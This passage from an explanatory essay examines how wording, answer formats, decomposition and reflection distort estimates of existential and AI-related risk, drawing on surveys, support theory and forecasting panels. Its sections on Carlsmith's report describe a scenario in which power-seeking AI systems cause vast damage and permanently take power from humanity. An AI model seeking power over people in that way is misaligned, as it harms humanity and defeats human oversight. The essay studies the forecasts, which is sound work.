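| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

A catastrophe that happens because humans can't control advanced AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader category. But the researchers' median estimate for it was twice as high. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. A smaller survey in 2022 had produced the same two medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The narrower question gives a way the catastrophe could happen, which may make it easier to imagine.

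In a separate question, the researchers had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% between possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. A respondent who gives extinction 50% on this question has only 50% left for everything else, which may discourage very high answers.

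AI has advanced a long way since 2023, so these figures are better evidence of how wording affects answers than of what AI researchers believe now.

The medians also don't show how much the researchers disagreed. The middle half of the answers to the first question spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers must have given 19% or more, while half gave the median of 5% or less.

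### Why people overstate small probabilities

People overestimate rare events even when they don't have to answer in percentages. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of about 40 causes. For scale, the researchers told one group that 50,000 people die each year in motor vehicle accidents and another that 1,000 die by electrocution.

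Botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, killed about two people a year. The typical estimate was 379 in the group that saw the motor accident figure and 88 in the group that saw the electrocution figure. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers. Heart disease killed about 738,000 people a year, and the two groups' typical estimates were 25,900 and 21,503, respectively. Students generally underestimated common causes like this one. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues explained why such errors happen and told participants to avoid them, but the participants could not.

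If people judge extinction the way they judge botulism, their first answers will be too high. The comparison is imperfect, because botulism kills people every year and appears in newspapers. A percentage scale could make the error much larger. The United States had about 205 million people at the time, so if the students had answered in whole percentages of the population, the smallest answer above zero would have meant about two million botulism deaths a year.

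Barron and Yechiam, in *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, discuss evidence that people can overestimate a rare event when asked about it and still give it too little weight when they choose, as students did with the unlabelled buttons. Some of the gap between people's first answers about extinction and their calm behaviour may therefore come from the difference between estimating and choosing, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the question made anyone more worried.

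People may also pick a percentage because it sounds low or high, rather than work out a probability. Ezra Karger, who helped to run the survey of college graduates, gives the example of Lina Khan, then the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked on a *New York Times* podcast how likely AI was to cause human extinction, she said, as he recalls, that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk, then gave a figure of about 15%. That would be a low number in a conversation about elections, but it is three times the median probability of human extinction in most of the surveys above.

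An answer of 50% is especially hard to interpret because some people say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they don't know. Suppose that 90 people out of 100 put the chance of extinction at 1% and the other ten write 50% because they have no idea. The mean is 5.9%, nearly six times what everyone with an opinion believes, while the median is still 1%. Such answers can therefore explain a high mean more easily than a high median.

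### Random error near zero

Random mistakes can raise small probabilities too, even if people have no tendency to exaggerate. Someone who believes the chance of an event is close to zero can't guess much too low, because the scale stops at zero, but they can guess much too high. Their estimates will therefore be too high on average. Near 100%, estimates will be too low on average for the same reason.

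Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, turned this idea into a simple model of how people judge probabilities. In the model, a person searches their memory for past episodes and counts how many included the event. They have a chance d of misreading each episode, by counting an event that wasn't there or missing one that was.

If the event is in a proportion p of the episodes, the person correctly counts a fraction 1 − d of those. They also wrongly count a fraction d of the remaining episodes, which make up 1 − p of the total. The average estimate is therefore

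p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d.

Suppose the true proportion p is 0.1% and people misread 5% of episodes. The average estimate is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 5%, or about 5.1%, and nearly all of it comes from misread episodes. The table shows the average estimate for other values of p with the same error rate.

| Probability without errors | Average estimate when d = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 15 million | 5.0% |
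| 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 86% |

The underlying probabilities in the first two rows differ by a factor of 15,000 but lead to almost the same estimate. If the model is right, an average answer of 5% is very weak evidence of whether people believe the risk is one in a thousand or one in several million. Correcting for the errors is also difficult, because the result depends heavily on the error rate d. An average estimate of 5% implies an underlying probability of zero if d is 5%, about 1.1% if it is 4%, and about 2.1% if it is 3%. The 5% error rate is only an illustration, and Costello and Watts used 25% in their own simulations.

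They tested the model on a case where the errors should cancel out. For any two events, the probability of the first plus the probability of the second must equal the probability that both happen plus the probability that at least one happens. In the model, errors add d to all four estimates and shrink the underlying probabilities by the same proportion, so the two sums should still be equal on average. In two experiments the sums were very nearly equal, although the separate estimates were biased.

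The model is harder to apply to extinction because nobody has episodes of human extinction to remember, although Costello and Watts say the errors could come from sources other than memory. The simplest version also predicts too few zeros. If a person checked 100 episodes, none of which included the event, and had a 5% chance of misreading each one, they would estimate zero less than 1% of the time. In the 2018 survey, 20% of people answered zero for the next century. Random error probably raises the average estimate, but it doesn't explain how most individuals choose their numbers.

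### Asking for "1 in X"

The most striking evidence that the form of the answer matters comes from a survey that accompanied a forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute asked experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts, to estimate and debate those threats. For comparison, it put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, a co-author of one of its reports.

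Karger, the institute's research director, described this survey in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in 2024 as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The graduates' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%. For extinction caused by AI, their median was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Karger first thought that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

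The researchers then went back to the graduates with a list of ten events whose probabilities are known. It included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The graduates had to answer in the form "1 in X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | First median divided by second |
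|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction within 80 years fell from 5% to about 1 in 15 million, which is less likely than a random baby growing up to be president. In natural log-odds, that is a drop of about 13.6, roughly 18 times the drop from 10% to 5%. In a world of 8 billion people, expected deaths fall from 400 million to about 530.

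The second answer isn't obviously more sensible. If the risk is the same every year, a chance of 1 in 15 million by 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. That is more than 13,000 times lower than the 1 in 87,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave as a probable upper limit for natural risks alone, even though it also includes nuclear war, engineered diseases and AI. The true risk could be as low as the graduates said, since 1 in 87,000 is only an upper limit, but humanity's track record is far too short to justify such confidence.

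The noise model can't easily reconcile the two sets of answers either. If the graduates had believed in a one-in-15-million risk all along, errors would have had to raise their estimate to 5%. In the model, the average estimate for an event that is less likely than not can't be lower than the error rate d, so an estimate of 2% for AI would mean that d is at most 2%. Errors that small could not raise such a tiny risk to 5%. This is only a rough check, because the model predicts means and these figures are medians, and people may make more errors on some questions than on others.

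### Three changes at once

The second survey differed from the first in three ways, any of which could have lowered the estimates. It asked for odds instead of a percentage, showed people a list of known probabilities, and went to people who had already answered the question.

The format could matter because people see percentages and odds in different contexts. They read that a candidate has a 40% chance of winning an election, and that the chance of winning a lottery is one in several million. When asked for a percentage, they may therefore think of numbers between 5 and 95, and when asked for "1 in X", they may think of very long odds. The same probability can also feel different in the two formats, so that a 0.1% chance of extinction sounds small to some people while a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds alarmingly large. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might answer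 0.1% on the percentage scale and 1 in 10 million on the odds scale.

The comparison risks could have helped people express a belief they already held. Karger suspects that when people give a low number, they often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. A person who writes 2% and then learns that lightning kills 1 person in 300,000 may realise they have called extinction 6,000 times as likely as being killed by lightning. If they didn't mean that, their second answer expresses the same belief more accurately.

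However, the list could also have acted as an anchor. To test this, the researchers ran another survey with the smallest probabilities removed from the list. Several people chose the lowest number left. Karger says these people might be very bad at judging small probabilities, or they might be trying to say that the risk is very low. In either case, their answers show only where they would rank extinction among the events on the list. They choose 1 in 300,000 if that is the lowest probability listed, and 1 in 10 million if that is the lowest.

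The 1978 study gives some idea of how much a comparison number alone can change estimates. All the students answered in numbers of deaths, but one group saw a comparison figure 50 times as high as the other's. That group's typical estimates were higher for most causes, but never by a factor of more than about five and a half. This is far smaller than a 750,000-fold change, so either the switch from percentages to odds caused much of that change, or beliefs about extinction are far easier to move than beliefs about familiar causes of death. The second is plausible, since most people know at least that heart disease kills more people than botulism.

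Being asked twice may also have changed people's answers. When they got the same question again with a list of very unlikely events, they could reasonably have concluded that the researchers thought their first answers were too high. Or they may have thought harder the second time.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the question to four new groups. Two would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X", and one group of each pair would see the comparison risks in the format it was answering in. In percentages, the chance of being killed by lightning would appear as about 0.0003%. If estimates were lower mainly in the groups that saw the comparison risks, those risks would be responsible. If they were lower mainly in the groups that gave odds, the format would be. Since each person would answer only once, repetition could not explain the result. Publishing the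 full distribution of answers would also help. If a tenth of the graduates had still said "1 in 2" in the second survey, the mean would have been at least 5%, however low the median was.

### Whether experts would change their answers as much

Politicians and journalists are more likely to cite experts' estimates than the public's, so it matters whether the answer scale changes experts' estimates as much. When Karger gave his interview in 2024, the institute had not yet asked the superforecasters or the experts the "1 in X" question.

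There are good reasons to expect a smaller effect here, since most of the experts had thought about these risks before the tournament and superforecasters have a lot of practice with probabilities. Grace and colleagues similarly argue that expertise and mathematical training might make AI researchers less susceptible to the effect. They add that researchers who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to give higher estimates, which suggests that seeing a few more examples of rare events would not radically lower their estimates.

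That last pattern doesn't show that thinking about AI's risks raised people's estimates, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to think about them. Thinking about AI also doesn't give anyone practice at telling a 1% chance from a 0.001% chance.

The form of a question affects AI researchers' answers too. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years it would take for machines to have a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task, and asked others how likely this was within a fixed number of years. The first group's answers implied 17 years and the second group's implied 34. That is a large difference for two ways of asking the same thing, although it is far smaller than a factor of 750,000.

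A much smaller shift than the public's would still matter. If superforecasters' estimates of extinction fell a thousandfold, their median would go from 1% to 1 in 100,000. If experts' estimates fell ten-thousandfold, their median would go from 6% to about 1 in 170,000. Both groups would still be far more consistent than the graduates, but a government that took their estimates literally would have much less reason to worry.

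The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing near-term accuracy* compares forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that the superforecasters and experts did substantially better than educated members of the public. But success on questions like these can't show whether someone is good at judging very small probabilities. A person who gave a 1% chance to each of 38 unrelated events would expect to see none of them happen about 68% of the time, while a person who gave each one a 1 in 100,000 chance would expect to see none almost every time. If none happened, the results would barely distinguish between the two forecasters.

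### Tests with known answers

Researchers can measure how well people judge small probabilities by asking about events with good statistics. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below 1 in a million. He told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people than lightning and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The actual chance is around 1 in 50,000.

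As Karger pointed out, one guess proves little, but Rodriguez's shows that comparison risks don't always lower an estimate. She had a reason to think stings were more dangerous than lightning, so the comparison raised her estimate. The graduates had nothing as concrete to help them decide whether extinction was more or less likely than a baby becoming president.

Pavel Atanasov, who works with the institute, was leading a large experiment of this kind in 2024. Early results suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate estimates of small probabilities than others. The experiment had collected forecasts from only a few hundred people by then, and Karger wasn't sure the result would last. He also said nobody yet knew whether people do better on such questions when they think hard or when they give the first number that comes to mind.

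Rodriguez asked whether lessons from lightning could apply to extinction, which has no death statistics. Karger replied that someone who has never looked up the figure for lightning may be just as uncertain about it as about extinction from AI, and in both cases has to turn a vague feeling into a number. He accepted that the cases still differ in an important way, because researchers can count deaths from lightning. If people overstate the chance of a fatal bee sting a hundredfold when they answer in percentages, that is a good reason to distrust their percentages for extinction, but it doesn't show that dividing those percentages by 100 would give the right answer.

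## What happens when the catastrophe is broken into parts

Splitting a catastrophe into parts can also change people's estimates of its probability, although a consistent person would reach the same estimate either way. When people list different ways it could happen and estimate the probability of each, the total tends to be higher than their estimate for the catastrophe as a whole. When they list steps that must all happen and multiply the probabilities, the result is often very small, and critics argue that it is usually too small.

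### Listing the ways it could happen

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some degree of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person at that moment. If A and B are the only two possibilities, the judged probability of A is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

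where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B.

Psychologists use "unpacking" to mean naming the separate ways an event could happen. In support theory, an unpacked description has at least as much support as the original. If A can happen only through A₁ or A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂), where s is support. The list may remind people of possibilities they had forgotten, and people often find an outcome more likely once they have imagined it.

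Suppose a woman's support for "humanity goes extinct this century" is 1 and her support for "humanity survives" is 19. She puts the chance of extinction at 1/20, or 5%. A researcher then asks about extinction "from nuclear war, an engineered disease, AI or anything else". If her support for these four possibilities is 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, the total is 2.5, and her estimate rises to 2.5/21.5, or about 12%, even though she has learned nothing new about the world. If the researcher also lists several ways humanity could survive, and this doubles her support for survival to 38, her estimate falls back to about 6%.

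Tversky and Koehler found this pattern when they asked people about causes of death in the United States. On average, people put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58%. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%.

People might have raised their estimates because they took the mention of a cause as a hint that it was common. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had participants take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants had no reason to take an arbitrary digit as a hint, but the average estimates for the digits still added up to more than 100%.

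The excess was smaller when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, and larger when the same evidence supported several possibilities. For example, worsening relations between the United States and China could make nuclear war, biological war and reckless AI development all seem more plausible. Someone who considers one cause at a time may forget that the same news also supports the others, and so raise each estimate too far.

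Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found sums above 100% in some cases and below it in others. If the same is true of judgments about extinction, one group's estimate of extinction and another group's estimate of survival may not add up to 100%, even when neither group has broken its outcome into parts.

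A higher total can be an improvement if the list includes a real danger the person had overlooked. But small overestimates also add up, as *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns. Suppose there are 20 independent ways for humanity to go extinct, each with a probability of 0.1%. The chance that at least one happens is about 2%. Someone who answers in whole percentages and gives each one 1% will get about 18%.

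### How the categories divide the outcomes

Estimates also depend on how a questionnaire groups the possible outcomes. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) found that people who spread 100% across a set of categories lean towards giving each an equal share. This can raise or lower an estimate of extinction. The table shows the estimates someone would give if they believed the chance of extinction was 1% but moved a tenth of the way from that belief towards equal shares.

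| Categories on the questionnaire | Extinction's total under equal shares | Answer for extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, survival | 50% | 5.9% |
| Extinction, four kinds of survival | 20% | 2.9% |
| Four causes of extinction, survival | 80% | 8.9% |

This pull toward equal shares could affect experts too. Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a median of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome. That is far below the 20% that an equal split across the survey's five categories would give, but some researchers might have given less if there had been more categories.

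### Multiplying the steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate an existential risk step by step. He considered the possibility that AI systems will take power from humanity by 2070. He was concerned with systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Such systems might seek power because it would help them achieve almost any goal.

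Carlsmith divided this scenario into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
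| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each of the six probabilities is at least 40%, but their product is only about 5%. Carlsmith thought the true figure might be a percentage point or two higher, because AI could seize power in ways that don't fit all six premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

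Small changes to the probabilities of the premises change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each one, with the last capped at 100%, raises the total to about 13%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise like the third deserves 30%, 40% or 50%, but the total is about eight times higher when all six premises are ten points up than when all six are ten points down. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

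In May 2022, about a year after he published the report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He left the six original probabilities in place, so readers can't tell which premises he had come to think were more likely.

### How other people answered the same premises

Open Philanthropy asked other people to review the report and give their own probabilities, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The overall estimates from the twelve reviewers whose figures he published ranged from about 1 in 5 million to more than 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest figure, mainly because he put the third premise at 0.1% and the fifth at 0.5%. The highest came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI.

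Most reviewers' overall estimates equal the product of their separate answers, allowing for rounding. They may have calculated the total instead of judging it directly, so the match is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was one clear exception. His six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He also worried that splitting the argument into stages makes the total too low.

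The forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters in September 2022. They first worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares the final medians from May 2023 with Carlsmith's own figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters alone, 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, 2023 |
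|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

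AI has improved greatly since 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to the risk today.

The table shows where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree, which can't be seen from their overall estimates of 5% and 1%. After discussion, the superforecasters' medians for the first four premises multiply to about 10%, close to Carlsmith's 14%. They differed much more over what would happen after AI had caused a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that the damage would grow until humanity lost power, while the superforecasters gave 5%. They also disagreed about the last premise, but Carlsmith considers that largely a question of ethics, because it depends on how bad it would be for AI systems to replace humans in power.

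Multiplying the median probabilities of the premises did not always give a lower answer than the median overall estimate. The product was three times the overall estimate in the first round and a fifth of it after the discussion. But each median can come from a different person, so a fairer test compares each forecaster's overall estimate with the product of their own probabilities for the premises.

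Thirteen of the 21 superforecasters gave a first-round total that matches the product of their own probabilities for the premises, allowing for rounding. Two gave totals far above that product. One forecaster's probabilities multiply to about 0.007%, but the stated total was 5%, around 700 times as much. The other's multiply to 0.4%, with a stated total of 15%. Both totals equal the forecaster's answer for the fifth premise. These two may have misread the final question, so the gaps aren't good evidence that they distrusted the multiplication.

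In another set of questions, the superforecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 at 40%, half of what they gave for the first premise. Carlsmith notes that the definitions differ, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, but he questions whether the difference justifies such a large gap. The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from loss of control of AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, which is higher than their 1% for power-seeking AI by 2070, but the two can be consistent because the 2.4% covers an extra 130 years.

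### Whether multiplying makes the answer too low

Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. His main example comes from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. Once Trump had passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two. Prediction markets put it at 74%, and he won the nomination.

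The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given that A has happened. Yudkowsky accepts this rule but objects that people put the wrong numbers into it. They may estimate the probability of a later step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. Even when they try to assume this, they find it hard to imagine how much their views would have changed.

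An invented case shows how large this error can be. Suppose that a catastrophe requires four steps, and that the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about the danger. In a careless world, each step has a 90% chance of happening. In a careful world, each has a 10% chance. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should give each step 50% when considering it alone, and four such steps multiply to about 6%. The correct answer is

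½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴ ≈ 33%.

The difference arises because each step that happens is evidence that the world is careless. After the first step, the chance of the second is 82%, not 50%. The chance of the third is then 89%, and that of the fourth is 90%. Anyone who answers 50% at every step will underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, and this matters more as the number of steps grows. If every step deserves 90% but a cautious person gives each one 75%, the combined probability is 42% instead of 73% for three steps, and 18% instead of 53% for six. Yudkowsky adds that people who have read about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially reluctant to say 90%, and that sceptics have a motive to list more steps.

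His remaining complaint is that the outcome may be possible without some of the listed steps. Carlsmith accepts this and describes the product of his probabilities as a lower bound. But he doubts that he has missed most of the danger, since nearly any scenario in which AI seizes power involves enormous damage and the loss of human control.

Jeff Kaufman had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could later be revived. Yudkowsky called this an egregious example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and that he could see only one realistic route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to imagine being surprised several times in a row. He also admitted that his first version included so many categories of "other" problems that together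 they had a 75% chance of preventing revival. Unpacking had raised his estimate of failure, just as it raises estimates of extinction when people list its causes.

Kaufman still prefers the method because it makes people think through what has to happen. Businesses use it to predict how many people who see an advertisement will buy the product, and he thinks it works much better for them than guessing the final figure. But businesses can learn from thousands of past customers, while nobody can observe how often AI systems take power after causing a trillion dollars of damage. Kaufman points out that two examples can't show whether the method usually helps or hurts. Silver's forecast is also a poor test because Yudkowsky chose it after Trump had done well.

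A single estimate of the whole event can hide very unlikely steps. Carlsmith gives the example of a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after you win the lottery, lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you. Anyone assessing that story should consider its parts separately. A long story about AI might contain a similar series of coincidences, and its detail might make it more convincing when it should make it less convincing. Carlsmith's solution is to divide an argument only where it really has separate parts, and to make any common cause a premise of its own. In the invented case above, the first question would be whether the world is careless.

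Soares takes a different view in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thinks several things must go right for humanity to survive, so a fair analysis should also list the conditions for survival and multiply their probabilities. If there were three such conditions and each had a 50% chance, the chance of survival would be 12.5%. Carlsmith found the suggestion useful but objected that none of the conditions Soares proposed is strictly necessary. For example, humanity might survive with little time to prepare if the technical problem turned out to be easy.

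Carlsmith lists the requirements for catastrophe, while Soares lists the requirements for survival. Both can multiply correctly and still reach opposite conclusions, because breaking an outcome into a list of requirements makes it look unlikely. Writing out both lists would expose the contradiction, but it wouldn't show which list is right.

### Carlsmith's own checks

Carlsmith tried to reduce these biases by rewriting his argument in three ways. In a shorter version, he gave a 65% chance that the AI systems would be possible to build, a 35% chance that safe ones would be much harder to build, and a 20% chance that the unsafe ones would then cause an existential catastrophe. These multiply to 4.6%, close to his original figure. He also wrote positive versions of the short and long arguments, in which he estimated how likely each step was not to happen. These implied about a 95% chance of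 avoiding the catastrophe.

This agreement is weak evidence that the wording and the number of premises don't matter, because Carlsmith deliberately made his answers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He didn't expect the exercise to remove much bias. A better test would give each version to a separate group of people who had never seen the others.

Soares answered the shorter version with 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and even that seemed a little low to him. He and Carlsmith used the same three premises, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 17, so they disagree mostly about how likely the individual premises are.

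### Estimating the risk in different scenarios

Forecasters can also divide the future into scenarios and estimate the risk in each one. The Forecasting Research Institute did this between 19 May and 10 June 2026 in a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the experts' median probabilities of a global catastrophe caused by AI, in which more than 10% of living people die within five years. This definition excludes some outcomes that Carlsmith's question covers, because humanity could lose power permanently without so many deaths. It also includes catastrophes from which humanity could recover, which Carlsmith's question does not.

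| AI-related global catastrophe | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The superforecasters and Carlsmith had disagreed about much the same step.

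To turn these figures into one estimate, a forecaster also needs the probability of each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and w were the probability of rapid progress, the overall risk by 2100 would be

w × 10% + (1 − w) × 2%.

A forecaster who gives rapid progress a 25% chance gets an overall probability of 4%, and one who gives it a 75% chance gets 8%. These weights are invented, and progress could also fall between the two scenarios. But the formula is a useful check, because someone who accepts both conditional figures and only these two scenarios can't consistently give an overall probability below 2% or above 10%.

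The experts' medians pass another basic check, that the risk from all causes is no lower than the risk from AI alone. In the rapid scenario, the median probability of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 15% for one from any cause and 10% for one caused by AI. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues had failed a similar check. LEAP also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

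Medians from a group need not fit together, even if each member's estimates are consistent, so further calculations from these medians can mislead. If AI's 2% is about 30% of the total in the slow scenario, the total should be about 7%, which leaves 5% for other causes. In the rapid scenario, subtracting 10% from 15% also leaves 5%. Experts therefore seem to expect the speed of AI progress to have almost no effect on other dangers, which may be true, but this calculation can't establish it.

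Three invented forecasters show why.

| Forecaster | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Probability of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |
| B | 2% | 4% | 50% | 3.0% |
| C | 8% | 40% | 90% | 36.8% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 50% | 3.0% |

Each forecaster has calculated their overall risk correctly. Putting the median risks and the median probability into the formula gives 6%, but the median overall risk is 3%. Using means also produces a mismatch, with the first three columns combining to 10.8% and a mean overall risk of 13.9%, because C gives both the highest risks and the highest chance of rapid progress. To find the median overall risk, a researcher would have to calculate each expert's total from that expert's own weights and then take the median.

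## What reflection and argument do to the first answer

People can also change their answer to the same question after thinking about it again or hearing an argument. Answering a second time without new information usually makes little difference. Imagining a particular outcome, whether extinction or survival, makes it seem more likely. In several studies, arguments that AI could wipe out humanity raised people's average estimate by one to eleven percentage points, though the researchers measured the effect only immediately afterwards.

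### Asking the same person twice

In 2008, Vul and Pashler asked people eight general-knowledge questions and then, without warning, asked for a second, different guess at each one. Overall, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. Another group made their second guesses three weeks later, and averaging helped them more, perhaps because they had forgotten how they reached their first ones. When Steegen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Flemish psychology students, averaging helped again, but the extra benefit of waiting was less clear.

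Averaging two guesses works when they fall on opposite sides of the truth. If a battle took place in 1700 and someone guesses 1720 and then 1690, the guesses miss by 20 and 10 years, but their average misses by only 5. When both guesses fall on the same side, their errors don't cancel, and a person who reasons the same way both times will usually repeat the same mistake.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, therefore tried to make the second guess differ more from the first. They had 101 students at the University of Basel guess the dates of 40 historical events. About half of the students then simply guessed again. The rest had to assume that their first guess was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and guess again with those reasons in mind.

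| Source of the second guess | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth | Fall in error from averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, guessing again | 7.9% | 0.3% |
| Same person, after assuming the first guess was wrong | 13.6% | 4.1% |
| Another person | 17.6% | 7.1% |

First guesses were typically off by about 131 years, so even a 4% improvement is only about five years. Among the students who looked for reasons they might be wrong, the second guess on its own was about 4.5 years closer to the truth than the first, a difference that could be due to chance. For 12 of those 50 students, averaging the two guesses reduced accuracy.

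*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement* disputes even this modest success. Herzog and Hertwig scored each student by the median improvement across the 40 events, so a student who repeated more than half of their answers scored zero, however much their other answers improved. Students without special instructions repeated their answers more often, but they did as well as the instructed students on measures that don't depend on how many answers people repeat. The benefit of averaging has more support, with Herzog and Hertwig (2013) citing studies of it going back to 1932, but it can be tiny. Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a survey in which the blog's readers guessed a distance twice. Their first guesses missed by 918 km on average, their second by 967 km, and the average of the two by 916 km.

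Nobody can check whether averaging two guesses about extinction makes them more accurate, and it isn't obvious which kind of average to use. The college graduates' median answer was 5% when they were asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds. The ordinary average of those figures is about 2.5%, more than 400 times their geometric average (the square root of their product), which is about 1 in 17,000.

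Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question about extinction risk that Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers. Many of these models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering, and Kauk tested every available level. Estimates made with no reasoning or maximum reasoning did not differ significantly from those made at a medium level. Maximum reasoning did make the models less certain, raising the top of their 90% intervals by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But the answers probably reflect published surveys of experts, as Kauk points out, so they are weak evidence of how people's estimates would change with more time to think.

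### Imagining how it might happen

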